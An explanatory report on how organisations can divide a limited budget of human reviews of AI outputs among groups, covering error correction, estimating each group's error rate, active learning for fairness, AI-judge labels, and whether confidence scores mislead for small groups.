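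For the test, Barach simulated hiring decisions by training a simple statistical model on census records and treating an income above $50,000 as advancing to the next stage. A candidate counted as harmed if the model rejected them but would have advanced them with the advantaged details. This applied to 0.9% of the 14,653 decisions, or about 130 people. No reviewer judged whether the decisions were wrong.

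The ranking also used the same pair of scores that defined harm. The software could have listed every harmed candidate from those scores alone, leaving reviewers only 0.9% of decisions to check. The 55% figure therefore doesn't show how well such a ranking would find errors that only a person can recognise.

Choosing by group did badly partly because the groups were so broad. Women made up 33% of the records, non-white people 14.5% and people aged 40 or over 44%. Together they probably covered about two-thirds of the data, so picking 5% of decisions from these groups was little better than picking at random. By contrast, group B in the running example produces only a tenth of the outputs but more than a third of the errors. The advantage of Barach's ranking shrank as the share of harmed candidates to be found rose. Finding half of them required reviewing 1% of decisions with the ranking and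 32% when choosing by group, while finding 80% required reviewing 34% and 57%.

Barach's results also show that an audit of individual decisions can miss a gap between groups. Reversing every decision that the protected details had changed raised women's rate of advancing from 8% to 45% of men's. Much of the remaining gap came from details that the audit treated as legitimate, such as education and working hours, so checking individual decisions wouldn't reveal it. Whether that gap is unfair is a separate question.

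### Combining group standards with individual scores

An organisation can use the group standard to decide how many reviews each group gets, and individual scores to decide which outputs reviewers check within each group. Charusaie and Samadi's rule does both at once by adding an adjustment for the group to an estimate for the individual case. Barach compared the ranking only with random review and review by group, so the audit doesn't test this combination.

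In the running example, suppose the organisation promises that no group will have more than 3% of its outputs wrong after review. Keeping that promise with random checks would take 2,250 reviews for A and 850 for B, about three times the budget. With confidence scores, it takes 225 for A and 550 for B. The other 225 reviews can go to A's doubtful outputs, which brings the total to 350 corrections a day. That is 50 fewer than if reviewers simply checked the least confident outputs, but B's error rate after review is 3% instead of 4%.

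These savings depend on the scores working in both groups. If B's scores were no better than chance, B would again need 850 reviews to reach 3%. With A's 225, the total would be 1,075, and the organisation could no longer keep its promise within the budget.

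## Using reviews to measure each group's error rate

Every plan that targets reviews depends on each group's error rate, which an organisation doesn't know when it starts. Sending all 1,000 reviews to group B makes sense only if the organisation knows that about 20% of B's outputs are wrong. A promise to keep every group's error rate below 3% means little if nobody can tell whether a group is at 2% or 6%. Some researchers therefore argue that some reviews must be used to measure error rates, even though those reviews correct fewer errors.

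Tax authorities have the same problem, because audits must both bring in unpaid tax and provide an accurate estimate of non-compliance in the whole population. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a case study with the US Internal Revenue Service, describes a method of selecting audits for both purposes. The method brought in comparable revenue and kept the estimate unbiased, but the estimate varied more by chance.

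### Why a queue of doubtful cases misleads

In the running example with confidence scores, which uses invented figures, reviewers check the 1,000 least confident outputs and find that 40% are wrong in each group. The groups look equally bad, although their real error rates are 4% and 20%.

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that if people mostly check high-scoring cases and take a simple average of the results, they can rank the worse of two services first, no matter how many cases they check. In its example, the better service has a true average quality of 0.625, but the average among the checked cases is close to 0.25 if people check very few low-scoring ones.

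The remedy is to give every output a known chance of review and weight each result by one divided by that chance. Suppose the organisation spends 800 reviews on a random selection of the 1,000 low-confidence outputs, and 200 on a random selection of the 9,000 high-confidence ones. A low-confidence output has an 80% chance of review, so each error found counts as 1.25 errors. A high-confidence output has a one in 45 chance, so each error found counts as 45. On average, reviewers find 320 errors among the low-confidence outputs and about 3.6 among the high-confidence ones. The weighted total is 400 plus 160, or 560, which is the true number of errors. Without weights, they would report an error rate of 32% instead of 5.6%.

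The 200 spot checks reduce the number of corrections from 400 to about 324 a day. Their estimate is also unstable, since finding two errors instead of four lowers the estimated total by 90. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) warns that giving cases a small chance of selection leads to large weights and unstable results. It leaves open what to do when nobody knows those chances, as when experts choose the cases. An organisation that learns about errors mainly from users' complaints has a similar problem.

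*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weights to decide how long the queue should be. People review every output below a confidence threshold (the queue) and spot-check the rest at a fixed rate. The method aims to keep the share of errors that go unreviewed at a chosen level, such as 10%. The threshold rises when a spot check finds an error and falls slightly when reviewers find one in the queue. At a 5% spot-check rate, each error found by spot check represents 20 errors, 19 of them unreviewed. Reviewers would have to find 170 errors in the queue for each of these to keep the unreviewed share at 10%, since the total would then be 190.

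This guarantee holds even if the scores are badly calibrated, but it doesn't limit reviews to a fixed budget. It also covers all outputs together rather than each group separately, and it is weak when errors are rare. A separate threshold for B would take almost three times as long to reach the same precision, because B has only 200 of the system's 560 daily errors.

### Sample sizes for small groups

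If reviewers check n randomly chosen outputs from a group with error rate e, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n). For a margin of m, the number of reviews is therefore

n = 1.96² × e(1 − e) / m².

Estimating B's 20% error rate to within 3 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0009, or about 683 reviews. If the organisation spreads reviews evenly over all outputs, only one in ten falls on B, so it would need about 6,830 reviews in total, almost a week's budget. One day's 1,000 reviews, spread the same way, would give A's error rate to within 1.3 points but B's only to within 7.8, so B's rate could plausibly be between 12% and 28%. Halving either margin would take four times as many reviews.

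Estimating the system's error rate on B's inputs in general takes 683 reviews. If the organisation only wants to know how many of B's 1,000 outputs today are wrong, about 406 reviews are enough, because they cover a large part of the total. Both figures are right only if reviewers recognise every error. If they notice only half of B's errors, they will measure a rate of about 10% however many outputs they check.

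deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, calculates what it costs to guarantee a standard for a small group. In the example, auditors want to certify that fewer than 5% of cases fail. They need 312 cases from a group to have an 80% chance of certifying it if it is good enough. If the group makes up 1% of all cases and the auditors sample evenly, they have to check 31,200 cases, a hundred times the group's own audit. For a group that makes up 10%, the figure is 3,120.

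An audit of the whole system can't replace measuring each group separately. Suppose the error rate is 15% for the small group, three times the 5% limit, and 2% for everyone else. deVadoss calculates that the system would pass an audit of 400 cases 85% of the time. It would almost always pass an audit of 1,600, because a larger sample measures the overall error rate more precisely, and that rate is below the limit.

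These figures all come from calculations on invented cases. The hundredfold increase in reviews applies only if auditors can't identify the group's cases beforehand. If they can identify them by language or document type, they can draw the 312 cases directly. Even then, a group with 100 outputs a day would take more than three days to produce that many.

### Neyman's rule

An organisation that can sample each group separately has to decide how many reviews to give each one. The standard rule is named after Neyman, for his 1934 paper *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*. Fienberg and Tanur (1995) describe a bitter dispute over who first found some basic results in sampling theory, but credit Neyman's paper with turning the mathematics into practical plans for large surveys.

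Let W be a group's share of all outputs and let S = √(e(1 − e)), which measures how much its outputs vary between right and wrong. To estimate the overall error rate, the organisation multiplies each group's estimated rate by W and adds the results. The variance of that estimate, which is its expected squared error, is the sum of W²S²/n over the groups. One more review in a group lowers the variance by about W²S²/n², so if a review costs c, the gain per unit of cost is W²S²/(c × n²). Under the best plan this gain is the same in every group, because otherwise it would help to move reviews to the group where it is higher. The number of reviews in each group must therefore be proportional to

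W × S / √c.

Groups get more reviews if they are large, are cheap to review, or have error rates close to 50%. If the organisation cares equally about each group's own error rate, W drops out and the number of reviews is proportional to S / √c.

In the running example, S is 0.196 for A and 0.4 for B. If a review costs the same in both groups, W × S is 0.176 for A and 0.040 for B, so B gets 0.040 / 0.216 of the budget, or about 185 of 1,000 reviews. If the two groups' rates count equally, B gets 0.4 / 0.596 of the budget, or about 671 reviews. The margins below are in percentage points.

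| Plan | Reviews of A | Reviews of B | Margin for A | Margin for B | Margin overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate | 900 | 100 | 1.3 | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| Neyman, overall rate | 815 | 185 | 1.3 | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| Same number | 500 | 500 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Neyman, each group's rate | 329 | 671 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

For the overall error rate, Neyman's rule hardly improves on reviewing both groups at the same rate. It shrinks the margin from 1.39 points to 1.34, a gain equivalent to about 7% of the reviews. The choice of plan matters a great deal for B's error rate, but the organisation can get most of the benefit without an exact formula. Giving both groups the same number of reviews would take about 1,117 reviews to match the combined precision of the last plan. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, a Statistics Canada paper, proves that small changes to the best compromise between proportional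 sampling and Neyman's rule make little difference.

Differences in review time affect the split less here than when the aim is to correct errors. Suppose a review takes 2 minutes in A and 6 in B, and the budget is 2,000 minutes. The rule gives A 718 reviews and B 94 for measuring the overall error rate, or about 220 and 260 for measuring each group's own rate. Reviews in B take three times as long, but this reduces the ratio of B's reviews to A's only by a factor of 1.7, the square root of three.

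The rule is hard to apply because S depends on the error rates that the organisation wants to find. A small pilot can provide rough values, but they can be badly wrong. Ten reviews of B would reveal no errors about one time in nine, and the rule would then put S at zero and give B no further reviews. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) recommends the rule of three for such cases, which means assuming an error rate of 3/n when n reviews reveal no errors. This is roughly the highest rate that fits the result at 95% confidence, and for ten reviews it is 30%.

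Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, also use pilots of ten, but their adjustment amounts to counting half an error in 11 reviews, or 4.5%, which is less cautious than the rule of three. Choi and colleagues also warn that simply pooling the pilot with later reviews can bias the estimate, because the pilot's results determine how many later reviews a group gets. They instead count the pilot outputs as known and use the later sample only to estimate the rest of the group.

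### Correcting cheap AI labels with human ones

An AI checker can label every output at little cost, but some of its labels will be wrong. Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human labels to correct for this:

estimate = average AI label for all outputs + average of (human label − AI label) for the reviewed outputs.

Suppose a checker flags 14% of B's outputs as wrong. People then review a random sample of 100 of B's outputs and find 20 errors, while the checker flagged 13 of the same 100. The checker's figure is 7 points too low in this sample, so the estimate is 14% plus 7 points, or 21%. Because the sample is random, the correction removes the checker's bias on average, however bad the checker is.

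A better checker makes the estimate more precise. If it flagged 11 of the 20 errors plus 2 correct outputs, about 66 reviews would give the same precision as 100 without it, provided the checker has labelled far more outputs than people have. Ye and colleagues use a tuned version of the estimate, which multiplies the AI labels by a weight between 0 and 1. If the AI labels are useless, the best weight is 0, and the estimate is just the average of the human labels.

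In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) calculates how much human effort a closely related method can save. For the same precision, the method needs at least 1 − R² times as many human ratings as would be required without AI, where R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI ratings explain. This minimum holds however many AI ratings there are. For example, if R² is 0.7, matching the precision of 200 human ratings takes at least 60 human ratings. With 2,000 AI ratings it takes 65, and with 400 AI ratings 100 are enough.

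Another way of using an AI judge can take more human work than it saves. Choi and colleagues used human labels only to measure how often a judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, then used those rates to correct its verdicts. This would have taken fewer human labels than a plain random audit in only 6 of 56 pairings of a judge and a model on MMLU-Pro, a collection of multiple-choice questions, and in none on a second test that included images. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it as the judge would have taken four times as many human labels as a plain audit. When most answers are right, a judge that accepts nearly all of them looks accurate, even if it rarely spots the wrong ones.

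### Learning where labels are needed

Ye and colleagues avoid a separate pilot by updating the plan after each human label. They start with three labels for each survey question and calculate how much one more would improve each estimate relative to its cost. The formula is w × A / (c × n²), where w is the question's importance, A is the variation that the AI predictions leave unexplained, c is the cost of a label and n is the number of labels so far. If A is 4 for a hard question and 1 for an easy one, each has ten labels, and w and c are both 1, the value is 0.04 for the hard question and 0.01 for the easy one. The first few labels can make a hard question look easy by chance, so they add to A an allowance for uncertainty that shrinks as labels come in.

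They compared their method with an ideal plan that uses the true value of A for every question. In simulations with 100 questions and 2,000 labels, their method's expected squared error was 3.4% higher than the ideal plan's, while an even split of the labels with the same kind of AI correction had an error 36.4% higher than the ideal plan's.

The gains were much smaller on the real 68-question survey, where the method saved at most 4.5% of labels. Below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, the even split was more accurate. The main problem was with questions that had only two possible answers, because a run of identical answers made a question look settled, and it then got fewer labels while its estimate was still wrong. A reviewer's verdict of right or wrong also has two values, so a small group could get too few reviews if its first few happened to find no errors. The method did better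 when the researchers made importance, cost and difficulty vary together, with errors up to 40% lower than under an even split.

Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, tested targeted review on a different task, estimating how much of $126 billion in grants to US universities was for research, based on the short descriptions in tax filings. Koomullil had human labels for 651 descriptions and revealed only those each review plan selected. The best practical plan trained a predictor on its first labels and used it to select the rest. With 100 labels in total, its error was 42% lower than that of a plan that only gave descriptions that covered more money a higher chance of selection.

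Targeting did badly when the predictor was overconfident. With 100 labels, Neyman's rule had a typical error of $2.39 billion, compared with $1.31 billion for selection by money alone. The rule almost never selected the predictor's confident mistakes, and when it did, they received very large weights. Basing half of each description's chance of selection on a uniform draw cut the error to $1.16 billion. A targeted plan should therefore give every output a minimum chance of review.

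Koomullil's study also shows a limit to what more reviews can achieve, because reviewers can disagree. The estimated total ranged from about $10.1 billion to $14.0 billion depending on which of three human readers supplied the labels. That range was 2.7 times as wide as the 95% interval for sampling error.

### When separate samples pay

Dividing a sample badly can make the overall estimate less accurate than not dividing it. Choi and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 questions into bands by the model's stated confidence, then drew 5,000 samples of 200 answers for each way of dividing the labels among the bands. The typical error in the estimated overall accuracy was 4.56 points when every band got the same number of labels and 2.46 when the numbers were proportional to band size. Neyman's rule, using the true error rates, did only slightly better, at 2.41. A plain random sample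 of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points. Equal numbers did worse because most answers fell into one or two bands, so many labels went to small bands that barely affected the total. Equal numbers may still suit a review that aims to measure the accuracy of each band or group.

Kim's calculations suggest that reviewing groups at different rates also brings only modest savings when an AI judge is more reliable in some groups than in others. It saves up to 12.9% of human reviews if the judge explains 80% of the variation in human ratings in one group and 10% in the other, but just over 2% if the figures are 60% and 30%. Kim also warns that a pilot may make the judge look more reliable than it is, which would lead the organisation to plan too few reviews.

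An organisation that only wants the overall error rate can sample in proportion to group size and lose little precision. Separate samples are useful when the organisation needs to know a small group's error rate, or when groups differ greatly in importance, review cost or the reliability of their AI labels. With few labels and no reliable estimates, reviewing the same number of cases from each group is a sensible way to start measuring each group's rate.

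Measuring a small group's error rate doesn't have to take much of the budget if the organisation can wait. In the running example, 23 random reviews of B and 6 of A each day would give both error rates to within 3 percentage points after a month. These reviews would use less than 3% of the budget. Reviewers would make at most about 12 fewer corrections a day than the 400 they could make by checking the least confident outputs. But if the developers change the system during the month, the estimates will mix the old error rates with the new ones.

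## Using reviews as labels to retrain the model

Correcting an output fixes one error, but the system will probably make the same kind of mistake again. If software keeps reading a handwritten 7 as a 1, clerks can keep correcting it, or the developers can retrain the software on some of the corrected forms. Those who favour retraining would review the outputs whose verified answers improve the model most, even if most of those outputs turn out to be right.

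### How active learning works

Active learning, as Danaee, Gaillochet and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation*, is a cycle:

1. Developers train a model on a small set of labelled examples.
2. They score each unlabelled example for how much its label is likely to teach the model.
3. They choose a small batch of examples with high scores.
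4. People label the batch.
5. Developers add the batch to the training set, retrain the model and return to step 2, until the labelling budget runs out.

When reviewers supply the labels, the unlabelled examples are the day's outputs.

Uncertainty sampling chooses the examples the model is least sure about, much like a review queue ranked by confidence. It can waste labels on near-duplicates, such as 50 blurred scans from the same faulty machine. Diversity sampling avoids this by choosing examples that differ from one another. *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes a common form, called representative-based, that chooses the examples that best reflect the whole unlabelled pool. Danaee and colleagues mention combining the two aims with little computation by drawing several batches at random and labelling the one with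 the highest average uncertainty.

Sampling by group sets how many labels each group gets. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) describes a version in which developers pick the most uncertain example from the disadvantaged group with probability p, and otherwise pick the most uncertain example overall.

A model can be unsure because it has seen too few similar examples or because the example itself is ambiguous, and a label helps much more in the first case. Branchaud-Charron, Atighehchian and colleagues (2021), in *Can Active Learning Preemptively Mitigate Fairness Issues?*, use a score called BALD to tell these cases apart. It compares the predictions of several slightly different versions of the model:

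score = uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of each version's prediction.

Suppose half the versions give a letter a 100% chance of being an "a" and the other half give it a 100% chance of being a "d". The average prediction is 50–50, but the score is high because the versions disagree, and a label would show which half is right. If every version gives 50–50, the score is zero because they agree, and the letter is probably illegible.

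### Labelling for the worst group

Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, propose taking each new training example from the group for which the model currently does worst. They identify this group as the one with the highest loss, a penalty for poor predictions, on a fixed comparison set of labelled examples. After drawing an example, they adjust the model slightly to fit it and measure each group's loss again. To get the final model, they average the parameters of all the versions produced during training.

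They prove a guarantee for models with a convex loss, such as linear and logistic regression, where training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. After T steps,

expected worst-group loss ≤ lowest possible worst-group loss + W × L / √T + 2R.

W is the furthest the model's parameters can move from their starting values, L is the steepest slope of the loss, and R is the largest error in measuring any group's loss on the comparison set. Taking four times as many steps halves the middle term, but more steps don't reduce R. R depends mainly on the group with the fewest comparison examples, so a group with few verified outputs weakens the guarantee for every group.

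In tests on two small datasets, the worst group's loss fell over time while the loss of other groups typically rose. On a set of 101,766 hospital records, the method reduced error for the two oldest age groups compared with ordinary training. All these records already had labels, so the tests show the effect of favouring the worst group, but not how much human work the method would save.

*Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (Shekhar, Fields and colleagues, 2021) adds a safeguard against misjudging a group from a few labels. In each round, its method draws two labelled examples from one group and uses one to train the model and the other to measure that group's error. It usually picks the group with the highest plausible error, which is the measured error plus an allowance that shrinks as the group gets more labels. But a group with fewer than t^ξ training examples by round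 t takes priority, where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developers choose. If ξ is 0.5, any group with fewer than 20 training examples at round 400 goes first. In synthetic tests, a method without this kind of exploration often settled on the wrong mix of groups.

Shekhar and colleagues prove that for many common classifiers, the gap between the worst group's loss and the best achievable level shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. The proof assumes that the best model for one group always does better on that group than on any other. Abernethy and colleagues object that this assumption often fails in practice. For example, a model trained only on handwritten forms might still read typed ones more accurately.

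The method worked well when the worst group was short of data. In a collection of face photographs, a model that classified people as men or women was least accurate for Asian people, who made up only 14% of the images. Directing labels to the worst group clearly raised the lowest group accuracy, compared with labelling equal numbers from each group or following the collection's natural proportions. The method helped much less with census records, where the worst group was white men, who already made up 63% of the data. Every method ended with about 80.5% accuracy for them, close to the most this type of model could achieve, so further labels for white men were largely wasted.

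Shekhar and colleagues try to remedy this by favouring groups whose accuracy has been rising with more labels. In a synthetic test where the worst group couldn't improve, their method raised the other group's accuracy by 4 points and left the worst group's about the same. Abernethy and colleagues suggest taking a fixed share of examples from the whole population instead. They also warn that if the labels reflect past discrimination, as hiring records may, a model that fits those labels better will repeat the discrimination.

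### Effects of uncertainty sampling on gaps between groups

Uncertainty sampling might narrow gaps without any information about groups, since a model is often unsure about kinds of input it has rarely seen. Branchaud-Charron and colleagues tested this on synthetic images of the letters "a" and "d", with red and blue letters as the two groups. In one dataset, each letter was mostly one colour, so colour was a misleading cue. In the other, one colour was rare. The table shows the average of three runs after people had labelled 10% of the images.

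| Labelling rule | Accuracy gap, misleading colour | Overall accuracy, misleading colour | Accuracy gap, rare colour | Overall accuracy, rare colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.7 points | 87.2% | 4.7 points | 88.5% |
| Random, equal numbers of each colour | 10.3 points | 86.9% | 2.4 points | 90.7% |
| BALD | 3.6 points | 91.7% | 2.1 points | 94.1% |

Sampling equal numbers of red and blue letters helped when one colour was rare but barely helped when colour was misleading, probably because the balanced sample still contained mostly red examples of one letter and mostly blue examples of the other. BALD narrowed the gap in both cases and improved overall accuracy. Danaee and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2023 simulation of fraud detection, in which uncertainty sampling reduced the difference in false alarms between groups.

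Their own study of synthetic brain scans shows that uncertainty sampling can also make a gap worse. The model had to outline a small brain structure, which the researchers had deformed in half of the scans. When they averaged uncertainty over the whole scan, the method chose more of the normal scans, although the model did worse on the deformed ones. The method also generally did worse than random labelling on a score that combines accuracy with equality between the groups. Uncertainty elsewhere in the scan probably outweighed uncertainty about the structure. When they measured uncertainty only around the structure, the method chose more of the deformed scans and the gap narrowed. Giving extra weight to the group with the lower accuracy cut the disparity by 75% to 86% compared with whole-scan uncertainty.

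However, random labelling often gave the best overall accuracy, and the gap between groups can shrink partly because the model does worse on the easier group. When Danaee and colleagues trained a model on equal numbers of both kinds of scan, its outlines scored 0.88 out of 1 for deformed scans and 0.93 for normal ones. Training on the same number of deformed scans alone gave 0.89 and 0.88. The gap almost disappeared, mainly because the score for normal scans fell by 0.05, while the score for deformed scans rose by only 0.01.

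The result can also depend on how researchers measure fairness. *FairBED* (Hedman, Alger and colleagues, 2026) compared uncertainty sampling with random labelling on three datasets. Uncertainty sampling narrowed the gap between the groups' average predictions on all three datasets, including from 0.244 to 0.181 on census records. But on the census records it also made the model rely more on group membership. Switching a person's recorded group changed the prediction by an average of 0.086, compared with 0.059 under random labelling. Neither measure shows whether the groups' error rates moved closer together.

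The model's starting point matters too. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) found that models already trained on large general datasets needed up to five times fewer labels with uncertainty sampling, because it picked out unusual cases such as rare product categories. Models without such training gained nothing or did worse. Branchaud-Charron and colleagues used a model pretrained on photographs, which may partly explain their good results. A poor first set of labels can also have a lasting effect. *Interpretable Active Learning* (2017) tried 150 starting sets. When a set left the model much less certain about some racial groups than others, the gap tended to persist as labelling continued. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) points out that uncertainty sampling also skips errors the model makes with high confidence.

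### Dividing preference labels between people and AI judges

Developers often train language models on preference comparisons, in which a person or an AI judge picks the better of two responses. A reward model learns from these choices to score responses, and developers use the scores to train the language model. AI judges are cheap but make mistakes, so developers have to decide which comparisons a person should judge.

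In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every comparison, then trained a reward model on those labels. They ranked the comparisons by how strongly the reward model agreed with GPT-4o's choice. They kept the labels with strong agreement, reversed those with strong disagreement, and asked people to label the most doubtful of the rest. They then trained a new reward model on the human labels and the most reliable AI labels, and repeated the process.

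On a dataset of conversations with an assistant, targeted human labels for 6% of the comparisons raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%, a gain 15.9 times as large as that from the same number of randomly placed labels. On a dataset of summaries, targeted labels for 7% raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%, 5.3 times the gain from random placement. These figures are averages over whole datasets, so a group of users with unusual preferences could still be badly represented.

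Accuracy depended on how the human labels were used in training as well as on which comparisons people labelled. In a separate test on the conversations, adding five rounds of targeted human labels to the AI labels raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8%. Accuracy reached 87.7% when the researchers also repeated each human label several times in the training data and left out the doubtful AI labels. An organisation that simply adds a few hundred corrections to a very large training set may likewise see little improvement.

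*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also focuses human labelling at first mainly on comparisons like those the reward model gets wrong or is unsure about. Later, two reward models, one trained only on verified human labels, select more data without human help.

Selecting the most informative comparisons can also make an AI judge less reliable. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, show that biases that cancel out in ordinary data may not cancel out in a selected sample. Suppose a judge overrates long answers about coding and underrates long answers about history. These errors could cancel out on average, but if the selected comparisons are mostly about coding, the reward model will learn to favour long answers.

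Du and colleagues' method uses a small sample of human labels and selects comparisons for the judge by how much they would reveal about human preferences after allowing for the judge's biases. It gives priority to information that would change the language model's behaviour. In tests with 17 judges, the shortfall from the best achievable behaviour was 29.1% smaller than with a similar method that ignored the judge's biases when choosing comparisons. Du and colleagues also show that their method can do worse than the similar one if developers estimate those biases badly.

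### Fewer errors now or later

Choosing outputs to review for their training value usually means correcting fewer errors that day. In the running example with confidence scores, whose figures are invented, reviewers correct 400 errors a day by checking the 1,000 least confident outputs. Suppose they move 348 of these reviews for one day from A's doubtful outputs to B's confident ones, because the model's confident mistakes in B are the most useful for retraining. They then correct about 139 fewer errors in A and 23 more in B, or about 116 fewer overall.

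Suppose the new labels then halve B's confident errors from 40 a day to 20, starting tomorrow. Retraining will have prevented 100 errors after five days and 120 after six, so the choice breaks even on the sixth day. The table shows the result under other assumptions, with today as day 0.

| Assumption | Day on which the choice pays for itself |
|---|---|
| Retraining prevents 20 errors a day from tomorrow | 6 |
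| It prevents all 40 of B's confident errors | 3 |
| It prevents only 5 errors a day | 24 |
| The retrained model is ready on day 30 | 35 |
| The same gain takes five days of such labelling | 33 |
| The gain shrinks by 10% a day | 9 |
| The gain shrinks by 20% a day | Never |
| A's error rate rises by 0.1 points, all among unreviewed outputs | 11 |

The gain can shrink because of drift, as the inputs change and the new labels become less relevant. It can also end suddenly if the organisation replaces the model. If that happens within five days, the gain never makes up for what the choice gave up. Frequent retraining produces the gain sooner.

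The gain also depends on whether the model can learn to avoid B's errors. More labels may help a speech recogniser trained on little speech in an accent, but they can't recover words that a recording didn't capture. If B's error rate falls in a small trial of a few hundred labels, more are probably worthwhile, though returns usually diminish. By the formula for Jamaican Patois, for instance, each further 17% cut in error takes twice as many new recordings as the last.

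Retraining reduces the errors that reach users by the full number it prevents only if reviewers would have missed them all. If retraining removed 20 errors a day from the doubtful outputs, reviewers checking those outputs would find 380 errors instead of 400, and users would still receive 160 wrong outputs. Retraining would then keep few errors from reaching users unless it also made the model more confident about some of those outputs, which would free reviewers to check others.

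The people harmed may not be those who benefit. In this example, A's residual error rises from 1.3% to 2.9% for one day, and B's falls from 4% to 2% starting the next day. Someone in A whose wrong output goes unchecked on the first day gains nothing from B's later improvement.

### Splitting labels between training and correction

An organisation that wants accurate totals or averages can also use human labels to correct its estimates after the model has run. It can't use the same labels for retraining and correction, because a model tends to do better on examples it was trained on, so those labels would make its remaining bias look too small. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* tested how to divide 1,000 human responses between fine-tuning a language model to simulate answers to a US diet survey and correcting the resulting estimate of average energy intake. Of the five splits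 tested, bias was lowest with 20% for fine-tuning and 80% for correction. Using more for fine-tuning generally made the estimate more precise but also more biased.

Across one diet question and two opinion questions, estimates from models fine-tuned on earlier survey answers were off by an average of 34.7%. Correcting the estimates with 100 human responses reduced this to 2.8%. But correction changes only the estimate, not the individual answers, so the study recommends using all the human responses for fine-tuning if the main aim is a better model. That aim better fits an organisation whose users depend on individual outputs.

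The correction that made the estimate for women worse came from a separate test with 100 human responses. It raised bias for women from 4.6% to 7.3% and lowered it for men from 13.9% to 8.7%. This narrowed the gap in bias between the sexes, and the estimate for women was still more accurate than the one for men. Correcting each sex separately might avoid the increase for women, but each correction would use only about half of the human responses.

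## Does confidence mean the same thing in every group?

Ranking outputs by confidence works well only if a score of 90% is about as reliable for a Tamil speaker as for an English speaker. In the running example with confidence scores, a doubtful output was assumed to have the same chance of error in either group. A real system may give high scores to its errors for one group, so that they never reach a reviewer. Or it may give low scores to everything it produces for that group, so that correct outputs fill places in the queue that could have gone to errors elsewhere.

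Both failures can come from a shortage of data. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2026) compares a sample of three people with a sample of 100, where nobody in either sample has some characteristic. The observed rate is zero in both, but the small sample is much weaker evidence that the characteristic is rare. A standard estimate for K cases among N people is (K + 1) / (N + 2), which gives 20% for the sample of three and about 1% for the sample of 100. A system that allows for sample size in this way will be less confident about small groups and will send their cases to reviewers first.

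Most models instead merge small groups into larger ones during training, so that a few examples don't influence predictions too much. This makes the models more accurate on average, but a small group then gets predictions, and probably confidence levels, that suit the larger one. Minorities are more exposed to both problems. In the US census records that O'Neill and Costello studied, 37% of non-white people belonged to sets of 25 or fewer people with identical recorded details, compared with 9% of white people.

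### Five classifiers and their worst groups

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that confidence can be badly misleading. They trained classifiers on five datasets that contain misleading cues, and formed a group for each combination of right answer and cue, such as men with blond hair. They then let each classifier answer only when its confidence passed a threshold, which they raised step by step.

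| Dataset | Model | Task | Misleading cue | Accuracy of the worst group's answers as the threshold rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 202,599 photographs | ResNet50 | Blond hair or not | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds, 11,788 photographs | ResNet50 | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Rose, then fell |
| CheXpert-device, 156,848 X-rays | DenseNet121 | Fluid around the lung | Support device, such as a chest drain | Rose, then fell |
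| CivilComments, 448,000 comments | BERT | Toxic or not | Mention of Christianity | Sometimes rose, sometimes fell |
| MultiNLI, 412,349 sentence pairs | BERT | How one sentence relates to another | Negation words | Rose slowly |

Overall accuracy improved on every dataset, so an organisation that looked only at that figure would have seen nothing wrong. On CelebA, however, the more confident the model was about a photograph from its worst group, the more likely it was to be wrong. That group was typically blond men, who appeared in only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs.

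Even where the threshold improved accuracy in every group, the worst group gained least. On MultiNLI, when the model answered half of the cases instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. The worst group's error rate therefore went from about 1.5 times the next worst group's to five times. The results were similar when the researchers measured confidence by how much a model's predictions varied as parts of the network were randomly switched off.

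To judge whether these scores treated groups neutrally, Jones and colleagues drew two reference curves for each dataset. Both keep exactly as many right and wrong answers as the real classifier does at each threshold. The "group-agnostic" curve picks those answers at random. The "Robin Hood" curve picks them to make the groups as equal as possible, by keeping right answers from the worst group and wrong answers from the best. Neither method could be used in practice, because both require knowing which answers are right. For the worst group, the real classifiers did substantially worse than even the group-agnostic curve.

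The researchers chose datasets on which models were already known to rely on misleading cues. For the X-rays, they also strengthened the cue, so that the presence of a device matched the diagnosis in 90% of the training images. The study therefore shows what can happen but provides little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

### The margin distribution

Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin, which is the model's confidence, made positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Confidence here is zero when a yes-or-no model gives both answers a 50% chance. On a chart of a group's margins, right answers lie to the right of zero and wrong answers to the left. Raising the threshold removes a wider strip of answers around zero. Whether accuracy rises depends on how many right and wrong answers remain.

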